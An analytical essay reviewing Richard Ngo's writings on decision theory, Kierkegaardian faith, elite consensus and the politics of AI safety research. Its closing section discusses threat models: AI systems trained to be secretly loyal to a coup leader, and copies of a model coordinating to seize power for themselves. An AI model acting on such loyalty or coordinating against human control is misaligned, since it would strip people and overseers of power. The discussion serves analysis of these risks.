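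There is some evidence that strangers' choices are correlated. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research showing that people vote much like others in their demographic group, and that they guess a group's behavior more accurately after being asked what they would do themselves. A person's own choice is therefore some evidence of what others will do, but these findings do not show that it is strong enough to double the odds of success. A large turnout may also provoke a crackdown, as some of the Hong Kong students may have feared. The paper discusses a similar problem in elections, where whatever draws one party's voters to the polls may also draw the other's, and reasonably argues that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. This is less reassuring for protesters, because the government can use troops against them.

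### What ordinary game theory can explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal theorist's basic reply, that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not just evidence of one. Much of what Ngo describes fits this view. If a woman walks out confidently and her neighbors follow, she has influenced them. If her friends can tell that she will desert them when the odds worsen, she has a causal reason to become more reliable beforehand. The theories disagree only about people who choose without learning what she chose, and Ngo thinks her decision should take them into account.

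She also doesn't have to give up causal reasoning because everyone is guessing about everyone else's guesses. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. A protest, like a coup, often has two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which no one does. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. They called such situations global games.

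Suppose it would take a share *s* of the population to topple the government, and each citizen has a slightly inaccurate private impression of *s*. A citizen whose impression leaves her exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others are more or less hopeful than she is. With no other information, she should consider every turnout from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so the chance of success is 1 − *s*. Given the payoffs above, she needs a chance of two thirds, so the threshold is *s* = 1/3. Nearly everyone marches if toppling the government takes less than a third of the population, and nearly everyone stays home if it takes more. The citizens' choices are closely correlated, yet each citizen reasons causally and treats her private impression, not her own act, as evidence about the others.

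This answers Ngo's claim that one cannot predict the others first and then decide, but only if everyone understands the game and trusts the others to reason well, which is a lot to assume. The single answer can also disappear when people share public information, such as a broadcast everyone hears, that is much more precise than their private impressions. Both outcomes can then be possible again, and game theory alone may not determine which will happen. Something like faith could decide the outcome, but that would not be a reason to reject causal decision theory.

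Ngo's appeal to faith also fits uneasily with his appeal to correlation. If a woman's joining makes 70 percent the right estimate, she can calculate that she should join. She needs faith only if the odds remain too low or she cannot work them out. Ngo has the second case in mind, because nobody can reason all the way through predictions of predictions. He thinks she has to decide anyway and hope that her decision will somehow change everyone else's.

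### Abraham and the princess

In the Book of Genesis, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham travels for three days to Mount Moriah, binds Isaac and draws the knife before an angel stops him. In *Fear and Trembling*, Kierkegaard tries to understand how Abraham could do this. He writes as Johannes de silentio, an invented author who admires Abraham but says he cannot understand him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Søren Kierkegaard* warns against assuming that Johannes always speaks for Kierkegaard.

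Johannes explains faith through a young man who loves a princess he can never marry. As a knight of infinite resignation, he admits that the marriage is impossible and gives her up, but he keeps his love alive inwardly and finds peace in his pain. A knight of faith gives her up just as completely, yet believes he will get her after all, "by virtue of the absurd", because for God everything is possible. Abraham likewise gives Isaac up, yet trusts that he will keep him or get him back in this life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this trust is a truer measure of Abraham's faith than his willingness to obey. Robert Adams (1990), in *The Knight of Faith*, takes "the absurd" to mean mainly the practical difficulty of renouncing someone and gladly accepting him at the same time.

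### The pragmatist and the two knights

Ngo borrows both knights and adds a third type, the pragmatist, who adopts an unreasonably strong belief only when he calculates that it will benefit him. This takes political skill and can bring him considerable success. But other people can tell from his voice, expression and changes of position that he will leave if the calculation changes, so they cannot fully rely on him.

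Ngo's knight of resignation is more dependable. He has accepted that he will probably die, and he fights with what Ngo calls "weaponized despair". But because he won't let himself think about success, he finds it hard to plan for it or inspire anyone else. The knight of faith looks directly at the worst outcome and sees nothing that would save him, but believes he will be saved. Others know he will stand firm and have to plan around him. Ngo's examples are George Washington giving up the presidency after two terms, Winston Churchill holding out against Nazi Germany, Gandhi committing himself to nonviolence, and Alexei Navalny returning to Russia.

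These people were brave, but their stories are weak evidence that faith works. Ngo chose them knowing how things turned out, and three of the four largely achieved what they wanted. The fourth, Navalny, was arrested when he landed in 2021 and died in an Arctic prison three years later, with Putin still in power. Churchill does not fit the description well, because he could see how Britain might be saved. He ended his most famous speech of June 1940 by looking forward to rescue by the New World.

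Ngo also departs far from Kierkegaard, whose subject is one person's relation to God. Abraham cannot explain himself to anyone, even his wife and son. Kierkegaard writes that one knight of faith cannot help another and that "partnership is unthinkable". He describes people who band together to feel braver as false knights, "sectarian" and deafened by their own noise. He contrasts Abraham with Agamemnon, a tragic hero who sacrifices his daughter for the good of the state and whose reasons everyone can understand. Ngo's four examples are much closer to Agamemnon than to Abraham, because they could inspire people only if their actions were understood.

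Ngo and Kierkegaard even disagree about what faith looks like. Ngo expects people to recognize a lack of sincere faith from the way someone walks. Kierkegaard says the knights of resignation have a recognizable walk, "gliding and assured", while his knight of faith looks like a tax collector, so people wouldn't notice him and couldn't rally around him. He strolls home certain that his wife has cooked him roast calf's head, although he doesn't have fourpence, and he is just as happy when she hasn't.

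### Ideas that come true because people believe them

Ngo uses "hyperstition" as a modern near-synonym for a leap of faith. The British philosopher Nick Land coined the term in the 1990s, and in an interview published in Delphi Carstens's *Hyperstition* (2009), he defined it as the experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. Unlike a superstition, which is merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps to make itself true. Land's examples include the fictional idea of cyberspace, which attracted investment that helped build the real thing, and the belief that Jerusalem has a special place in world history, which led people to fight over the city and so gave it that special place.

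Ngo applies the word "hyperstition" to capitalism, the ideology of progress and artificial general intelligence. He thinks choosing whether to believe in them is like choosing whether to join a coup, but much harder to reason about because of their scale. Hyperstition differs from Kierkegaard's faith more than the word "synonym" suggests. Abraham does not think his believing will make God spare Isaac, whereas investors who believe in a technology pay for the engineers and equipment it needs. This is ordinary causation, which a causal decision theorist can accept. The effect of belief is limited, though. In the late 1990s, investors who were enthusiastic about the internet paid for a great deal of cable, but their enthusiasm did not save most of the companies they favored.

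### Objections to faith

If faith begins where calculation stops, it is hard to tell from wishful thinking, and people may place it in a terrible cause. Ngo raises this problem himself. He thinks Kierkegaard's only good answer is that God is worth having faith in, and he adds that even Abraham seems mistaken to a modern atheist.

Kierkegaard takes seriously the danger that someone will imitate Abraham. He imagines a man who hears a sermon praising Abraham and goes home to kill his own son, to the preacher's horror. Kierkegaard says he would ride with such a man all the way to Mount Moriah, telling him at every stop that he could still turn back. He insists that the act would be a crime unless the man loved his son as completely as Abraham loved Isaac. But only the man can judge whether he does, so this test doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to stop him.

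Ngo suggests acting from positive motives, such as love or excitement, directed at values that many people share, though he offers no simple recipe. Others will then recognize something of themselves in the person who acts, and the shared values become a Schelling point. People who act from personal fear give others much less to join. Those who act from fear for their group may attract followers, but Ngo thinks they will create a neurotic and self-destructive movement.

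This helps explain why some kinds of faith spread, but it does much less to explain why they would be good. Many young men who volunteered for war in 1914 loved their countries and were excited to go. Their values were widely shared on each side, which is partly why the armies were so large. Ngo's test covers only motives, so he would need a further test of the values themselves.

One reader on LessWrong cited Albert Camus's criticism of Kierkegaard's leap in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). Camus thought people should admit that the world gives them no final meaning and live without appealing to anything beyond it. The reader was mainly interested in a weaker point, that someone can believe there is no ultimate meaning without being miserable. Ngo's essay does not discuss Camus, but the objection is weaker against Ngo than against Kierkegaard, because a marcher's faith concerns what other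 people will do that day, not whether the universe has a purpose. Camus's view does suggest that she could march without believing she will win. Ngo would probably count her as a knight of resignation, but Camus would deny that she has to despair.

Another reader doubted that knights of faith accept that their case is hopeless. A rational person tossing ten coins expects about five heads. The reader thought that people who seem to have faith expect ten, because there is a slight chance of it and they badly need it to be true. But the knight in Ngo's description seemed to expect twenty heads from ten coins. The reader asked why, if expecting ten is closer to the truth about such people, we shouldn't just talk about the power of wishful thinking.

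Twenty heads is closer to Kierkegaard's idea of faith than ten. He says that the absurd is not the same as the improbable, and that someone who hopes without first facing the impossibility does not have faith. Schönbaumsfeld, in *The Aesthetic as Mirror of Faith in Kierkegaard’s Fear and Trembling*, argues that the usual reading leads to paradox because it seems to give the knight inconsistent beliefs. Ngo does not need such a strong idea of faith. His uprising will succeed if enough people come, so it is closer to ten heads than to twenty. Optimism is also more useful in a crowd than at a coin toss, because people may respond to someone's confidence, but this does not establish how much optimism is justified.

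Six months after publishing the essay, Ngo added a postscript saying he felt hesitant about having focused so much on popular revolt. Marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, he wrote, but it is also "very mob-like", and it does not ensure that the next government will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries learned through great suffering. The worked example assumed that success was worth 10 points. If one successful revolt in three brings in rulers who treat the protester as badly as a failed revolt would, success is worth nothing to her on average, and she should stay home however many others are marching. Ngo wrote that he was now more interested in faith directed at building "a just, well-governed coalition", though he was not yet quite sure what he meant by that.

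## Ngo's application of these ideas to AI politics

In a 2025 sequel to the essay, Ngo tried to explain how the people who run a country's government, newspapers and universities sometimes change their minds together without anyone telling them to. Someone who hears that a revolt has begun only has to decide whether to join it, but these people take positions on hundreds of questions.

### The consensus of power

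Ngo defines a consensus of power as the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite, with more powerful people counting for more. These include norms about which ideas are respectable and which factions deserve favors. A norm can survive even if almost everyone, including the powerful, dislikes it. For example, an editor may not mind that a colleague has broken a norm, but she expects others to punish anyone who tolerates it, because they expect the same of one another. So she criticizes the colleague too, which gives the next editor a reason to do the same. Ngo calls the people who reliably enforce such norms "apparatchiks", after the officials of the Soviet Communist Party.

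A conspiracy could also make an elite act in unison. Conspirators follow leaders, so they can carry out complicated plans, but an opponent can defeat them by exposing those leaders. A consensus has no leaders to expose, and it reacts slowly because each member waits until a new position is clearly safe.

Ngo's example is the Democratic Party's replacement of Joe Biden as its 2024 presidential candidate. He imagines that leading Democrats each wanted Biden to go but did not want to speak first, until his poor televised debate gave them all a moment to speak at once. Ngo adds that conspirators strong enough to remove Biden would have chosen someone more electable than Kamala Harris. This argument is weak. Biden endorsed Harris on the day he withdrew, and she could take over the campaign's money more easily than anyone else, so well-organized conspirators might have chosen her too.

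Ngo thinks threshold models fit this kind of coordination poorly because they allow only two options, while members of an elite take positions on many related issues at once, each based on what they think others expect. He would like a formal model but does not have one. Without one, the idea is hard to test, because one can explain any outcome by saying that the elite had a consensus if it moved together, or lacked common knowledge if it did not.

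His main example is "wokeness", a word used mostly by critics for a kind of left-wing politics concerned with race, gender and sexuality. Ngo believes that it spread through American institutions with hardly any leaders because everyone knew that the people in charge would give in to activists' demands, and that each time someone gave in, it took more courage for the next person to refuse. He takes the puzzle of how this could happen with so few leaders from Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who opposes democracy and who calls the universities and the press "the cathedral" because they seem to act as one organization. Supporters of these causes would describe the same events differently. The largest protests, in 2020, followed a video, seen by millions of people, of a police officer killing George Floyd, and institutions may have moved together because the people in them were sincerely appalled by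 it.

One reader objected that scholars in the humanities had long ago explained how a ruling class comes to share its ideas, and that Ngo was inventing new words for their work. Ngo was not surprised, but he wanted concepts informed by game theory. Another reader thought "apparatchik" was the wrong word, since a Soviet official got his power from the party, while Western activists get theirs from civil society, where people associate freely. But Ngo's mechanism doesn't require a party, only people who expect others to punish them. A third reader raised a stronger objection, that leaders ignored demands for outright communism and embraced causes that left their power intact. If so, leaders' interests helped decide which demands succeeded, and people's fear of one another explains less of the outcome.

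Ngo thinks people who deal closely with an elite overestimate how stable its norms are, because everyone around them is trying to look sincere. He says most advocates of AI regulation took positions that would sound reasonable in Washington and did not plan for a sudden change in what counted as reasonable. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought that change, and outsiders then took the risks of AI into mainstream politics. He names Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was not enough.

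Insiders did a good deal too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A public list of signatories helps create common knowledge, since everyone who signs can see who else has signed. Perhaps fewer insiders would have signed if the more radical letter had not come first, but the order of events alone is not enough to establish that.

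### Two fears about AI

Shortly before the November 2024 US election, Ngo gave a talk in Boston to followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He published the talk the following March. He argued that two trends were shaping politics: technology lets very talented people affect far more of the world than they once could, and growing bureaucracy makes it harder to get anything done.

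Ngo connected each trend with a different fear about AI. The first trend makes some people fear anarchy. If a chatbot can help a few terrorists make a biological weapon, they want the authorities to control who can use it. People worried about bureaucracy fear that a few officials, companies or AI systems will gain power over everyone else, so they want to keep AI open and decentralized. Banning the release of models that anyone can download would reduce the danger of anarchy but could increase the danger of concentrated power, because companies and governments would keep their own models. Ngo associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Elon Musk, and he worried that the AI safety movement would split along the same lines. He suggested building checks and balances into the way governments use AI, like those the American constitution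 places on people, but said he did not yet know what they would look like.

The trends are rough, as Ngo said, and readers found problems with both the economics and the politics. He blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth, noting that the American economy grew by about 55 percent between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's by about 35 percent. But the American population grew by about 20 percent and the EU's by about 5 percent, so output per person rose by about 29 percent in both. Another reader pointed out that the American left also worries about concentrated power, and wants to break up large technology companies because of it.

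The split has not been as complete as Ngo feared. In 2026, a reader told Ngo on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of his short posts, that Democrats and Republicans were sponsoring AI safety bills together. The reader still expected the issue to become partisan by 2028, because more voters would care about it.

### How safety arguments came to justify faster progress

In August 2026 Ngo turned to the AI safety field itself in *What just happened?*, a series of posts on the history of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Many in the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, or what AI systems can do. Ngo argues that they mostly sped up capabilities instead. He calls this pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

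Much of his evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Alignment researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems, but it also made better products. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger without this training. Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

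Researchers often told themselves that if they didn't build these chatbots, someone else would. But *What just happened?* points out that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all worked on them, so the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher making the same excuse. Here Ngo applies the decision theory from "Power Lies Trembling". He advises people to assume that they are choosing for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them or may be reasoning the same way.

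People can also underestimate their own influence when others contribute less than they promised. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, equal to about 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. But according to a press report that Ngo cites, OpenAI only ever received about $133 million in charitable money, so Open Philanthropy's share was more than a fifth.

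One commenter used Ngo's rule to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone who feared AI refused to work at the leading companies, it would be built by people who didn't fear it. A researcher who follows the rule still has to work out whether the result would be good. Another commenter thought that anyone worried about self-deception should avoid functional decision theory, because it is not well defined and other people cannot easily check the reasoning. This is a serious problem for Ngo, who wants a rule that makes it harder to invent excuses.

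### Fear and other explanations

Ngo thinks that people in the field, including himself, went along with bad arguments because they were afraid to criticize anyone powerful. When he worked at OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that faster progress in software would make AI safer, because without it, unused computing power would build up and a later discovery could put it all to use at once. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power. Looking back, he thinks he flinched from the possibility that Altman was insincere.

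While writing *What just happened?*, Ngo also discovered that he had once "strong-downvoted" (cast a vote with extra weight against) a post critical of AGI companies. He thinks he did it because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been. By his own definition he was acting as an apparatchik, since a downvote is a small punishment that discourages other critics. This is better evidence than most recollections, because the vote was still on record and the story is unflattering to him. But it is only one vote, and he is guessing at his motive years later.

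Wei Dai, a longtime writer on LessWrong, offered a simpler explanation, that people are very bad at strategy. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did the most to found the field and had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that the institute's plan began with a scientific problem, so it could fail without doing much damage. Another reader thought capabilities had advanced faster because they were easier to advance. On this view, warning people about AGI would inevitably inspire some of them to build it, even if researchers made no avoidable mistakes.

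Other readers doubted that the results were bad. One argued that Anthropic has done some good alignment research, and that it is better to have a leading company that worries about AI seizing power and might support a pause. Ngo thinks this reasoning can be circular, because a company that trusts its own good intentions can always decide to keep its lead and put off the sacrifice that was supposed to justify the lead.

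Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise very capable AI, wrote under *What just happened?* that he would have made many of the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticizes, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does. But he thought Ngo had not weighed the benefits, such as that today's models mostly don't cause havoc and that people can monitor their written reasoning. Ngo answered that much of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He therefore relies on a narrower claim, that people who keep producing the opposite of what they promised should not have great power. That claim still needs some comparison with what would have happened without those people because, as one commenter objected, people have not made a problem worse just because they could have done more to solve it.

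Ngo did change his mind on some points. A reader showed him that Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of the AI companies, had praised an early paper on training with human feedback. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time, although another reader explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the paper's measurements of how the method breaks down. Ngo also withdrew an accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after seeing new evidence. He would have been less likely to discover these errors if he had kept his suspicions private, which somewhat supports his case for open criticism.

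### What it costs to speak or refuse

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who agrees with much of Ngo's criticism, doubted that many people were in a position to follow his advice. In early 2023 Kulveit's group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group kept quiet about these ideas, got almost no credit for doing so, and had trouble finding money and keeping staff. Kulveit also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving it, while someone wise enough never to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

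Ngo hopes that a few brave people can set an example, but other commenters on *What just happened?* thought money would defeat better norms. One imagined Anthropic giving away $5 billion and asked who would receive it. Another argued that the field lacks the political will to restrain companies and negotiate with China, and will not find it inside AI companies.

Ngo says he lost a job offer because he was open about his views. In 2026 he accepted an offer from Resolution, a new alignment research organization with a grant of up to $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution withdrew the offer after he told it about a politics course he runs, whose topics include racial differences in IQ and "anti-white racism". Ngo says that Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, was more concerned that his tweets might put off academics Irving wanted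 to hire, and that Irving claimed he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing views. Ngo did not think any particular academic had complained, so Irving seems to have been guessing how others would react. The guess may have been right. Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought Resolution had reason to worry, said he objected to Ngo's attitudes, not to his holding taboo hypotheses. His example was that Ngo had shared material from an account called Department of Deportations, whose tweets Stein-Perlman considered cruel and hostile to racial minorities. Ngo replied that he had shared only one of its posts, and agreed that the account was distasteful but would not call it reprehensible. Other readers thought that an organization doing original research should tolerate people with unpopular politics. Resolution does accept some inconvenient opinions about its own field, since *Resolution has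 a new Agent Foundations team* says that most AI safety work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

### Do people hide their views about AI?

If fear kept researchers quiet, some of them must have had doubts they did not express in public. Two people who replied to *What just happened?* remember such doubts or the pressure to hide them. One joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, when the staff's guidance was that researchers asked about existential risk from AI should dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of work inside the company, and the resistance came from middle managers rather than the top, much as one would expect from a consensus without a leader. The other had worked at OpenAI and recalled telling the people behind WebGPT that their argument about honesty was obviously weak, a disagreement outsiders would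 not have known about. These two recollections cannot show how common such silence was.

Members of the public seem less reluctant. In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. People who say this to a pollster may still misjudge how many others agree, even though they are not falsifying their preferences in that interview. To find out, a pollster could copy the 1970s study of segregation and ask people what they think about AI risk and what they think most others believe. If most people were worried but thought they were in a minority, publishing the results might change what they were willing to say.

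Politicians may be in a similar position. ControlAI, a campaign group, has privately briefed many British lawmakers on the dangers of superintelligence, and by December 2025 more than 100 had publicly supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A growing public list makes it safer for the next politician to sign, as Kuran would expect. But ControlAI may have persuaded lawmakers who had no hidden view to reveal, because they had never thought about superintelligence before the briefing. Those who agreed to meet it were also probably more sympathetic than other lawmakers.

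Ngo doubts that the lessons of protest under authoritarian regimes carry over to AGI companies. An employee who criticizes her company may lose her job, her friends or valuable shares, but she will not go to prison, and she can leave. However, if critics resign one at a time, each departure leaves fewer people inside for the next critic to join, as also happens when critics of a regime emigrate.

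OpenAI's employees did once act together, but on behalf of their chief executive. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too, and Altman was back within five days. This looks like one of Singh's coups, but the letter is not clear evidence that the employees' expectations of one another decided the outcome. Many had a good reason to sign regardless of what their colleagues did, because they owned shares that might have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

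### Coups that need fewer people

AI may eventually change the kind of coup that Singh studied. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. A head of state might deploy military AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to her, or let only a small group use the most capable ones for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

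Suppose a coup succeeds if it has half of a country's military strength. A general who commands only people must win over half of them. If machines that obey him provide 40 percent of the strength, he needs only another 10 percent of the total, or a sixth of the human forces. Officers who know this are more likely to expect him to win, and so to join him. Once the machines provide half the strength, he can succeed without the officers, whatever they expect of one another. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 feared that their orders would be disobeyed, a fear they would not have had with machines built to obey.

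AI systems could also make a coup harder. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd until he sees enough of his comrades firing, but an AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would keep refusing no matter how many others complied. This safeguard would depend on how the system's developers had trained it and whether anyone could check this.

AI systems might seize power for themselves, and they could coordinate more easily than officers do. A copy of a model could largely predict what other copies will do by considering what it would do itself, so it would have to guess less than a colonel does about the colonel in the next garrison. In his exchange with Marks under *What just happened?*, Ngo compares the people who control AI to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because his subjects were divided. Copies of the same model may be much less divided.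 Ngo suspects that training every copy of Anthropic's model Claude to have the same strong character will help the copies cooperate, which is good if that character is good but dangerous if it has a hidden flaw.
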